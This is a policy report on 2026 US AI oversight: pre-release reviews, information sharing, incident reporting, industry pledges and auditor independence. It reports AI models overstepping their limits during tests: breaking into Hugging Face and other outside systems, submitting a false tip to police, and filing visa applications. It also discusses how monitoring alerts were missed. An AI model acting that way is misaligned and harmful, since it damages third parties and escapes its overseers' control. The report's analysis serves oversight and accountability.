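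The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds alone. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't recall them or add safeguards to every copy, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The main loss is early access to open models from American developers. Nolan notes that the exclusion also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but these companies were unlikely to send unreleased models to an American intelligence agency, and CAISI can test their models after release, as it did with Kimi K3. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, took part in the August meetings. Huang had met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework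 under wraps* (2026), though there is no direct evidence that he asked for the exclusion.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, including safeguards, and don't spend weeks on an early version that the developer later changes. But by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to tests in early May, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent it.

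The framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. It would also limit "employees" from accessing the model. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but it could instead mean government employees, which would fit the order's concern with insider risk. If Nolan is right, taking part would be much more burdensome, because a company might have to restrict its own engineers' use of its best model for up to 30 days.

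Several groups of officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. Before the briefing, Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way, so parts of it may be less new than one might assume from the secrecy.

### What outsiders could learn about Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came up for release a month after the framework was finished. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the administration that the release would be late, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At a meeting of G20 ministers on 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model. He said the process was voluntary, "But we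 of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra broadly the next day.

Altman called the review a "productive process". He may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The release came less than 30 days after the delay was reported on 7 August, and neither side has given the dates of the review. The public also doesn't know whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered model, what the testers found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

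OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's own safety policy and the time it needed to strengthen safeguards, so the delay itself is not evidence that the government's review worked. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. This resembles the trusted partners' stage, except that it applied to only some of the model's functions, and the public got the rest. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any government role in choosing the testers.

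### Does the framework need to be secret?

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. One White House official, quoted in Axios, responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Pressure to publish the framework began immediately. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participants under the Freedom of Information Act. It received no documents and sued four agencies, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The coalition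 letter of 9 September had 28 signatories, from the consumer group Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

None of this had made the framework public by the autumn. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats were still pressing for it on 6 October. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, including who has access to the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House issued a statement about the Accord on 3 December, but CNA's report of it contains nothing new about the framework.

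The critics make three main complaints. Companies can't sensibly join a process whose terms they have not read, and people familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that some may stay out for this reason. Secrecy also favours the largest developers, who know the terms and in some cases commented on them. Finally, the public cannot check who has taken part or what resulted.

The usual argument against publishing a cyber threshold is that it would help attackers, and this is convincing for the test itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A published NSA benchmark would lose its value in the same way. If it used flaws that nobody had yet repaired, publication would also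 reveal them to attackers. Publishing an exact passing score could reveal which attacks the government believes its networks can withstand, and a developer could train a model to score just below it.

The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a broader defence. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real purpose of the review is to give the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to withhold findings, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't know how to apply.

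Even the threshold could be public in general terms. OpenAI publishes its definition of the Critical level, which does not help anyone break into a computer. De Mooy points out that American export rules have for decades stated the encryption key lengths and hardware performance at which controls begin, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the American secrecy with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

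The reply about attackers applies even less to the rest of the framework. It gives no reason to hide the length of a review, the confidentiality terms or what a developer can do about a decision it thinks is wrong. There is a reason to keep the trusted partners' names secret for a while, because a list of organisations holding an unreleased model that is good at hacking would be useful to thieves. That reason doesn't extend to the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published rules for getting it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, refuses the Democratic one and tells nobody. There is no sign that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect.

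De Mooy's alternative is a public screen followed by a secret test. The screen could be a threshold for the computing power used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in some American proposals, or a general description of hacking abilities. Before it finished training Heron, Larkfield would then know to contact the government, and the NSA would still run its classified benchmark.

Computing power is a crude measure, as De Mooy acknowledges. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and further training can make a model much better at hacking without taking it over the threshold. The threshold should therefore be low, since a developer that contacts the NSA unnecessarily under a voluntary scheme loses only some time. It should also be accompanied by a description of worrying abilities, to catch small but dangerous models. Publishing these criteria with a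 contact address and standard terms would largely solve the problem of companies being unable to join a scheme whose rules they cannot read, without revealing any test questions.

Making the screen public would do less to reduce the advantage of the largest developers. Some open-model companies told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A public screen might strengthen that preference, because companies could more easily advertise that they had passed a known review. Letting open models into the process would help more. The harm to small companies may also be limited. Sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, and a firm outside it has no 30-day wait. Secrecy does the most harm to a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, because it has to plan a launch without knowing what the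 government will ask of it.

The senators worry instead that business and government customers may switch to Chinese models if American ones disappear through a "black-box" process. The administration shortened its review to protect the American lead over China, so it has reason to take this objection seriously.

Neither a screen nor a test provides the disclosures needed to check who takes part. De Mooy proposes yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. Such figures would reveal nothing about the benchmark. For now, the public depends on the companies for this information, and it knows that the government reviewed Astra because Altman confirmed it in an interview.

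## How do companies and agencies share information about dangers?

An agency that tests a model learns about the dangers it thought to test for. Companies discover many other dangers during ordinary work, and they have to decide whom to tell and how soon based on what they have found.

A developer may find that its model has a new dangerous capability, like Astra's skill at hacking. At first only the developer knows. Agencies that defend networks or track biological weapons need the news weeks before release so they have time to prepare. Rival developers need it too, because their next models may be able to do the same thing. The warning can be short because it doesn't need to explain how the company trained the model.

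When a model finds a vulnerability in someone else's software, whoever was running the model has the information, whether that is a developer, a bank or a criminal. The software's maintainers need to know within days. Almost everyone else should be told only once there is a fix, because attackers can use an early announcement to find the flaw.

Information about incidents, in which a model causes harm or acts without permission, is harder to share because it is often split between the developer and the victim. The developer has records of what its model did and the victim knows what happened to its systems, but neither may know the other is involved. The victim needs to hear about the incident within hours so it can change passwords and look for damage. A fuller account within days lets other developers check their own tests for the same fault. An agency needs reports from all of them to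 see whether separate incidents have a common cause.

### Why a company may stay silent

The most obvious reason a company might not disclose a danger is liability. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July 2026 for its models' attack on Hugging Face. A month later the Alabama attorney general's office sent it a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also sued OpenAI, which calls the case "completely without merit" in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

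Antitrust law can make companies wary of sharing information with each other. If three developers compare notes about a dangerous ability and then all delay their next models, a court might see the delay as either a safety measure or collusion. Sharing information with an agency carries a different risk, because it may later be released through a freedom-of-information request. A company can also lose legal protection for a trade secret by failing to keep it secret. Even a brief warning can help rivals. If a developer reports that hacking ability jumped suddenly after a certain kind of training, its competitors learn that this training works.

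American law already deals with most of these worries for ordinary cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called the 2015 Act here to avoid confusion with the agency CISA) protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or with the government. The middle column below follows the list of protections in Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

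| Reason for silence | Protection in the 2015 Act | What a scheme for AI would still have to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Immunity for monitoring one's own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat | Lawsuits over the incident itself |
| Antitrust law | Exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information with each other | Joint decisions to delay a model |
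| Public-records requests | Exemption from federal, state and tribal records laws | Reports about dangers other than cyber threats |
| Trade secrets | Sharing does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege | Leaks by whoever receives the report |
| Help to rivals | None | What a warning leaves out, and who gets it |

The Act also allows federal agencies to use the information only for cybersecurity purposes, according to Perkins Coie. A company therefore has less reason to fear that a report about a weakness will end up with an unrelated regulator.

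The Act has two gaps that matter for AI. It protects companies that share information about an attack, but it does not excuse a company whose own model carried out the attack, so it would have given OpenAI little protection in July. It also covers only narrow categories of information. A software flaw fits them, but a model's ability to design pathogens is not a cyber threat indicator, and neither is a false statement that a model sends to the police. Lawmakers could copy the Act's protections for these cases, but they would have to write new definitions.

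The risk that shared information will help a company's rivals is more a problem of how the sharing is designed than a legal problem. A neutral body can receive the full report and pass on only what others need to protect themselves. A company can also tell an agency everything and tell its competitors much less.

### Is the 2015 Act still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force until 11 December 2026, and will expire then unless Congress extends it. The Act had a ten-year limit and first expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute that shut down much of the government. Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again for a few days after 30 January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed a renewal through September, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).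 A stopgap budget then extended the Act to December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

The lapses seem to have done little harm. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the first one had a limited effect on sharing, though it gives no figures. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protections, which it did, so the lapses are weak evidence of how companies would behave if the Act expired for good. Short extensions also make planning difficult, because a company that sets up a reporting system this winter doesn't know whether the law will protect the reports it sends next spring.

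Congress could still renew the Act for longer. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The main obstacles have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in July, and their leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up renewal over free speech.

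### The channels that exist

Companies share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is broader than the 2015 Act because it covers what models can do as well as flaws in software. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share.

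The events of July 2026 are not an encouraging example of information sharing. Anthropic started looking for break-outs in its own tests on 23 July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this was in response to OpenAI's public disclosure two days earlier, and mentions no private warning. OpenAI had seen agents going online without permission in late May, but it had not yet grasped how serious this was, so it may have had no warning to give.

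The government now has a channel for sharing information about software flaws. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA and CISA. Under the White House text, the clearinghouse should keep organisations from unknowingly duplicating each other's software scans, confirm the flaws they find, and help distribute fixes. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

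ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes Gold Eagle's sorting tool, which CISA and the Treasury released in August. Someone whose AI tool has found a software flaw submits a report, and the sorting tool checks it and removes duplicates, since several companies may point similar models at the same popular program and find the same fault. Reports that pass open a case in VINCE, an older platform where the finder, the software's maker and professional coordinators work out a fix before anyone publishes the flaw.

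Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix anything. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, says companies may hesitate to report flaws, especially ones that have no fix yet, until they know what legal protection they will get.

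National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* gives one reason to trust the set-up. A federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University built and runs VINCE. The centre must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, which makes it close to the neutral body that would ease worries about rivals. CISA planned to launch a successor, VINCE-NT, in September and to require all reports meant for the agency to go through it after 17 November, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. The university's role in the new platform is unclear, so the reassurance may not last.

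So far Gold Eagle has received and sorted reports. Officials promised repairs at unprecedented speed and scale, but public accounts don't show how many flaws the programme has helped to fix. It also relies heavily on the 2015 Act. In a July letter, industry groups told House leaders that the administration considered the programme "fundamentally at risk" without the Act's protections.

The third channel is a proposal in the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, which would pass AI-related security warnings to operators of critical infrastructure. Banks, electricity companies and other industries have had such centres for years. The AI centre can't yet be judged because it has no public record of warnings, and Gold Eagle now does part of the same job. A centre could still be useful for sharing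 information that Gold Eagle isn't designed to handle, such as a new way of misusing models.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about voluntary reporting

In several incidents in 2026, AI models acted on real systems without permission. No federal rule specific to AI set out when their developers had to report such incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the affected party knew | Company's public disclosure |
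| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Mainly 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 21 July |
| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after finding evidence that its own models were responsible, but it took much longer to find that evidence. A monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI has since acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response.

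Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery that OpenAI was the source, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

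The quick disclosure is weaker evidence for voluntary reporting than it first appears, because the attack was already public and the police already had a complaint, so OpenAI risked being exposed by someone else if it kept quiet. But OpenAI later published far more than an admission. It promised a technical report (OpenAI, 2026) and released 37 pages on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day, after OpenAI had given them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

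However, OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, and the warnings that its staff missed came in May and June. The groups therefore examined how the agents behaved during the attack, while OpenAI gave its own account of how people had failed to stop it. An investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine.

Anthropic's July disclosure is a better test of willingness to share information. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The two it could reach hadn't noticed and would probably never have found out. Anthropic told them three days after finding the incidents and published an account three days later. In September it reported that a search of 481 million transcripts had brought the total to four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according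 to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

One company's openness seems to have encouraged or pressured others to come forward. But Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's admission, and the earliest it found dated from April. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Anthropic might have found them much later.

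The false tip took the longest to detect and report. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions prohibited creating accounts and making purchases but did not cover submitting forms. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

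A false tip submitted by Anthropic's Claude went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic's July review had covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a different kind of test. After discovering it, Anthropic took nine more days to tell the police, which is slow for one phone call, even about a harmless message. The company was preparing a report on several incidents at the time. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it briefed the White House on the incidents involving American government bodies and notified each agency.

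### Would a reporting duty have been faster?

A pending federal rule will require most larger companies in critical sectors to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. The rule will likely take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. By the 72-hour standard, OpenAI was fast, Anthropic's July notices were roughly on time, and the notice to Philadelphia was six days late.

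But the rule would not have required any of these notices. It applies to a company that suffers an incident, so it would cover a victim such as Hugging Face more naturally than the developer whose model caused the damage. A victim also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Because the 72 hours start only when a company believes an incident has happened, the rule would not have shortened the 72 days during which Anthropic knew nothing about the tip. A duty to report would have to come with a duty to monitor tests, because otherwise companies that monitor their models less would have fewer incidents to report.

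The president's Super Intelligence Force is now considering such a duty, and its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that incident reporting was a central priority, according to MeriTalk. Clayton pointed to another Anthropic case, in which the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. The force has until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. One bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to pass reports of serious incidents on to congressional leaders, De Mooy notes. State laws on frontier models already require some reports.

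Clayton wants candid conversations with companies, but also says that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for it. Both positions are reasonable, but companies are less likely to be candid if they might be punished. Aviation eases this conflict with confidential reports that regulators mostly don't use to punish the people who send them. An AI law could require companies to promptly tell the victim and the government what happened, and protect the more detailed account of causes that follows. Victims could still sue over the harm, and other developers would learn how to avoid causing similar harm.

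The Accord asks companies to make sure that their models don't access systems in unintended ways, but Infosecurity Magazine's account of the Accord's controls includes no promise to contact victims outside the company.

### The cryptography findings

In November 2026 the companies reported discoveries rather than failures. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American standards, though the group expects the attack to improve. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards.

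Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the government about weaknesses they did not publish. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that there were unpublished discoveries about codes now in use, separate from the lattice work. American officials urged a faster switch to newer codes but saw no immediate and widespread threat.

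The NSA then also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times story summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

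Because the government asked, the companies warned it early about the weaknesses and kept the details to a small circle. Both requests were fairly easy for the companies to agree to. Neither company was at fault for a weakness in codes that other people had designed, and neither wanted to cause a leak that exposed its own customers. A pause would have been harder to accept, because both companies would have had to give up research in which they are ahead. The NSA can't compel a pause under a voluntary arrangement. It also can't independently verify whether the companies have told it everything they found, or whether either has quietly slowed down.

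The companies may also be cautious because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use a weakness before anyone repairs it. The 2015 Act limits how agencies use shared information, but that limit was written for threats to networks and may not cover new mathematics.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their work. She says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is strongest against a long pause. If two American companies stopped work while other groups were months from the same results, the pause would give everyone a few months to replace weak codes, but after that defenders would know less than attackers. Her view is compatible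 with a short delay in publishing a particular attack while engineers repair the systems it threatens. An agency could also persuade companies to accept such a delay much more easily than a long pause.

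## What have AI companies pledged in public, and have they kept their word?

Most of what companies tell agencies about their models stays private, but anyone can compare the text of a public pledge with what the company does afterwards. The leading American developers have made three major pledges: the White House commitments of July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Accord of 29 September 2026. None carries a penalty, so their effect depends largely on whether outsiders can tell when a company has broken its promise.

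### The three texts compared

The 2023 commitments are the broadest. Companies promised to test their models for dangers and let outsiders do the same, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect their models' weights from theft, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024.

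When the second group of companies signed, the Biden White House (2023) presented the pledges as a first step that companies could take at once while officials worked on regulation. The signatories said they would keep the pledges until rules on the same subjects came into force. President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the pledges.

The July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. On a strict reading, a company that always trailed the leader could keep releasing models without the pledge ever applying. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. That closed the gap, though each company still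 had to judge for itself whether a new model was more powerful "overall".

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu AI from China. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that each company pledged to publish how it measures the risks of its frontier models and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not sufficiently reduce the risks. Under the full text, each company would also set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework containing them before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. After the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, a group of participants had already written an open letter arguing for enforceable rules over voluntary measures, Fortune (2024) reported.

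The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It contains four "layers of controls and audits" and a promise to meet regularly.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Must a company ever hold back a model? | No specific condition | Yes, if it cannot bring the risk below its own threshold | No |
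| Clauses an outsider can check | Rewards for reporting flaws; published reports on new models | Whether a framework exists, contains thresholds and came out on time | Whether the company has named an auditor and a board committee |
| Clauses too vague to break | "Advancing privacy"; "protecting children" | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | "Robust" controls |
| Dates in the text | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |

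Outsiders can most easily check a commitment to do something specific and publicly visible, such as running a programme that pays people for reporting flaws in a company's AI systems. But nobody can say what would count as failing to advance privacy. When Wang and colleagues tried to score that part of the 2023 text, they gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They came to doubt whether commitments this general mean anything.

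The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is the most demanding commitment in the three texts, but it is hard for anyone else to hold a company to it, even through public criticism. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and can change the threshold.

### The Accord's four layers

The first layer is internal controls. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal. The third is an independent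 external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows what each layer might add. The company's monitoring raised an alert in June, but staff overrode it. An internal checking team could have asked how often staff dismissed such alerts. An outside auditor could have set off a false alarm to see how staff responded. A board committee with both reports could have told management to make tests stop automatically after an alert. These steps might well have prevented the attack, and none of them requires a new law.

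However, all four layers are either inside the company or under contract to it. No report has to go to the government or the public. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the idea of independent auditors but wants them to report to an independent federal agency instead of the chief executives, according to The Standard's *As public fears of AI grow, Trump digs in on voluntary safeguards*.

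The Accord's wording is also noncommittal. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States criticizes it. The committee sets security conditions on foreign investments, and by law its agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" build the four layers, and the negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out both words. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly.

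This reading is slightly too harsh. Near the end, the signatories make an imprecise promise, calling the controls and audits critical to a safe future and adding that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A bigger problem is that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or suggest a way to measure them, as the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky complained in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A company can therefore satisfy the first layer with almost any monitoring system it already has.

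President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks has argued that securities law and other existing powers would penalise a company that ignored problems its auditors found, but safety advocates told Reuters that such powers take effect only after harm has occurred.

The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Executives from Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir had all signed the 2023 pledges. Palantir's missing signature matters little, because the Accord is aimed at companies that train and deploy frontier models. A narrower group also avoids a fault of the 2023 pledges, which asked some companies to guard model weights although they developed few models or none. But Microsoft's missing signature is a real gap,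 because the company has frontier models and has agreed to let CAISI test them.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the four layers go little further than what the leading companies had already promised. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, credits the signatories with one advance over 2023, promising to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. But the Accord itself refers only to working with an external auditor or evaluator. Individual companies made the promises to embed people separately.

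The regular meetings may matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for developers to slow down together and said they would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government even to discuss it. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord could serve as that waiver in practice. It might make the Justice Department reluctant to sue over the meetings, but it would give much less protection against private lawsuits, since a pledge cannot change antitrust law. One such lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly.

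### What is due by January, and what has no date

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration on 3 December, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A company's statement that it has one |
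| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company or auditor gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Possibly a statement that it met |

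These dates make the Accord easier to check. A company that has not hired an external auditor by December 31 has plainly broken its promise, while the September text contained hardly any promises that could be broken so clearly. The last item is much weaker. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee has not met can say that it tried.

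Stan notes that the five commitments set no deadline for auditors to finish their work. They also set no dates for fixing the faults an auditor finds, publishing any results, or agreeing on shared standards for all six companies. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve and meet every deadline before an audit had begun. Its board committee would then review compliance in January without an outside report.

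The president's Super Intelligence Force negotiated these dates. Its three vice chairs, who serve under Jay Clayton, come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing giving the force a role in enforcing the pledge. After the force's first meeting, on 15 October, the White House said that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would lead a working group on carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

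The 2023 pledges had no such working group. Wang and colleagues say the main design flaw of those pledges was the lack of any mechanism to monitor them or report progress to the public. This time, officials followed up with the companies within about two months and obtained target dates, but the group has no announced power to punish a company that misses one. Clayton told CNBC that wrongdoing would be a matter for the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department.

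The force may not last long enough to see the results, because the White House set it up for 120 days. Its report to the president is to cover, among other things, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline, so the force will have to say whether the voluntary approach is enough before any auditor is required to deliver anything. An extension of a few months would help, as would a request to see the first audits.

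### What makes an outside auditor independent?

The Accord calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the term. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The one-page text also has no rule on who may dismiss an auditor after an unwelcome report. Two sets of terms from autumn 2026 show how much latitude this leaves.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

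OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

The agreed scope may be the most important of these terms. For example, OpenAI's brief for the outside study of the Hugging Face attack excluded the weeks when its own staff missed the warnings. Someone with an employee's access is more likely to notice when relevant records fall outside the assignment.

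Redactions that are narrow in principle can also remove a great deal. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check this conclusion. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but a company could give the same reason for redacting almost anything important about how it trains models.

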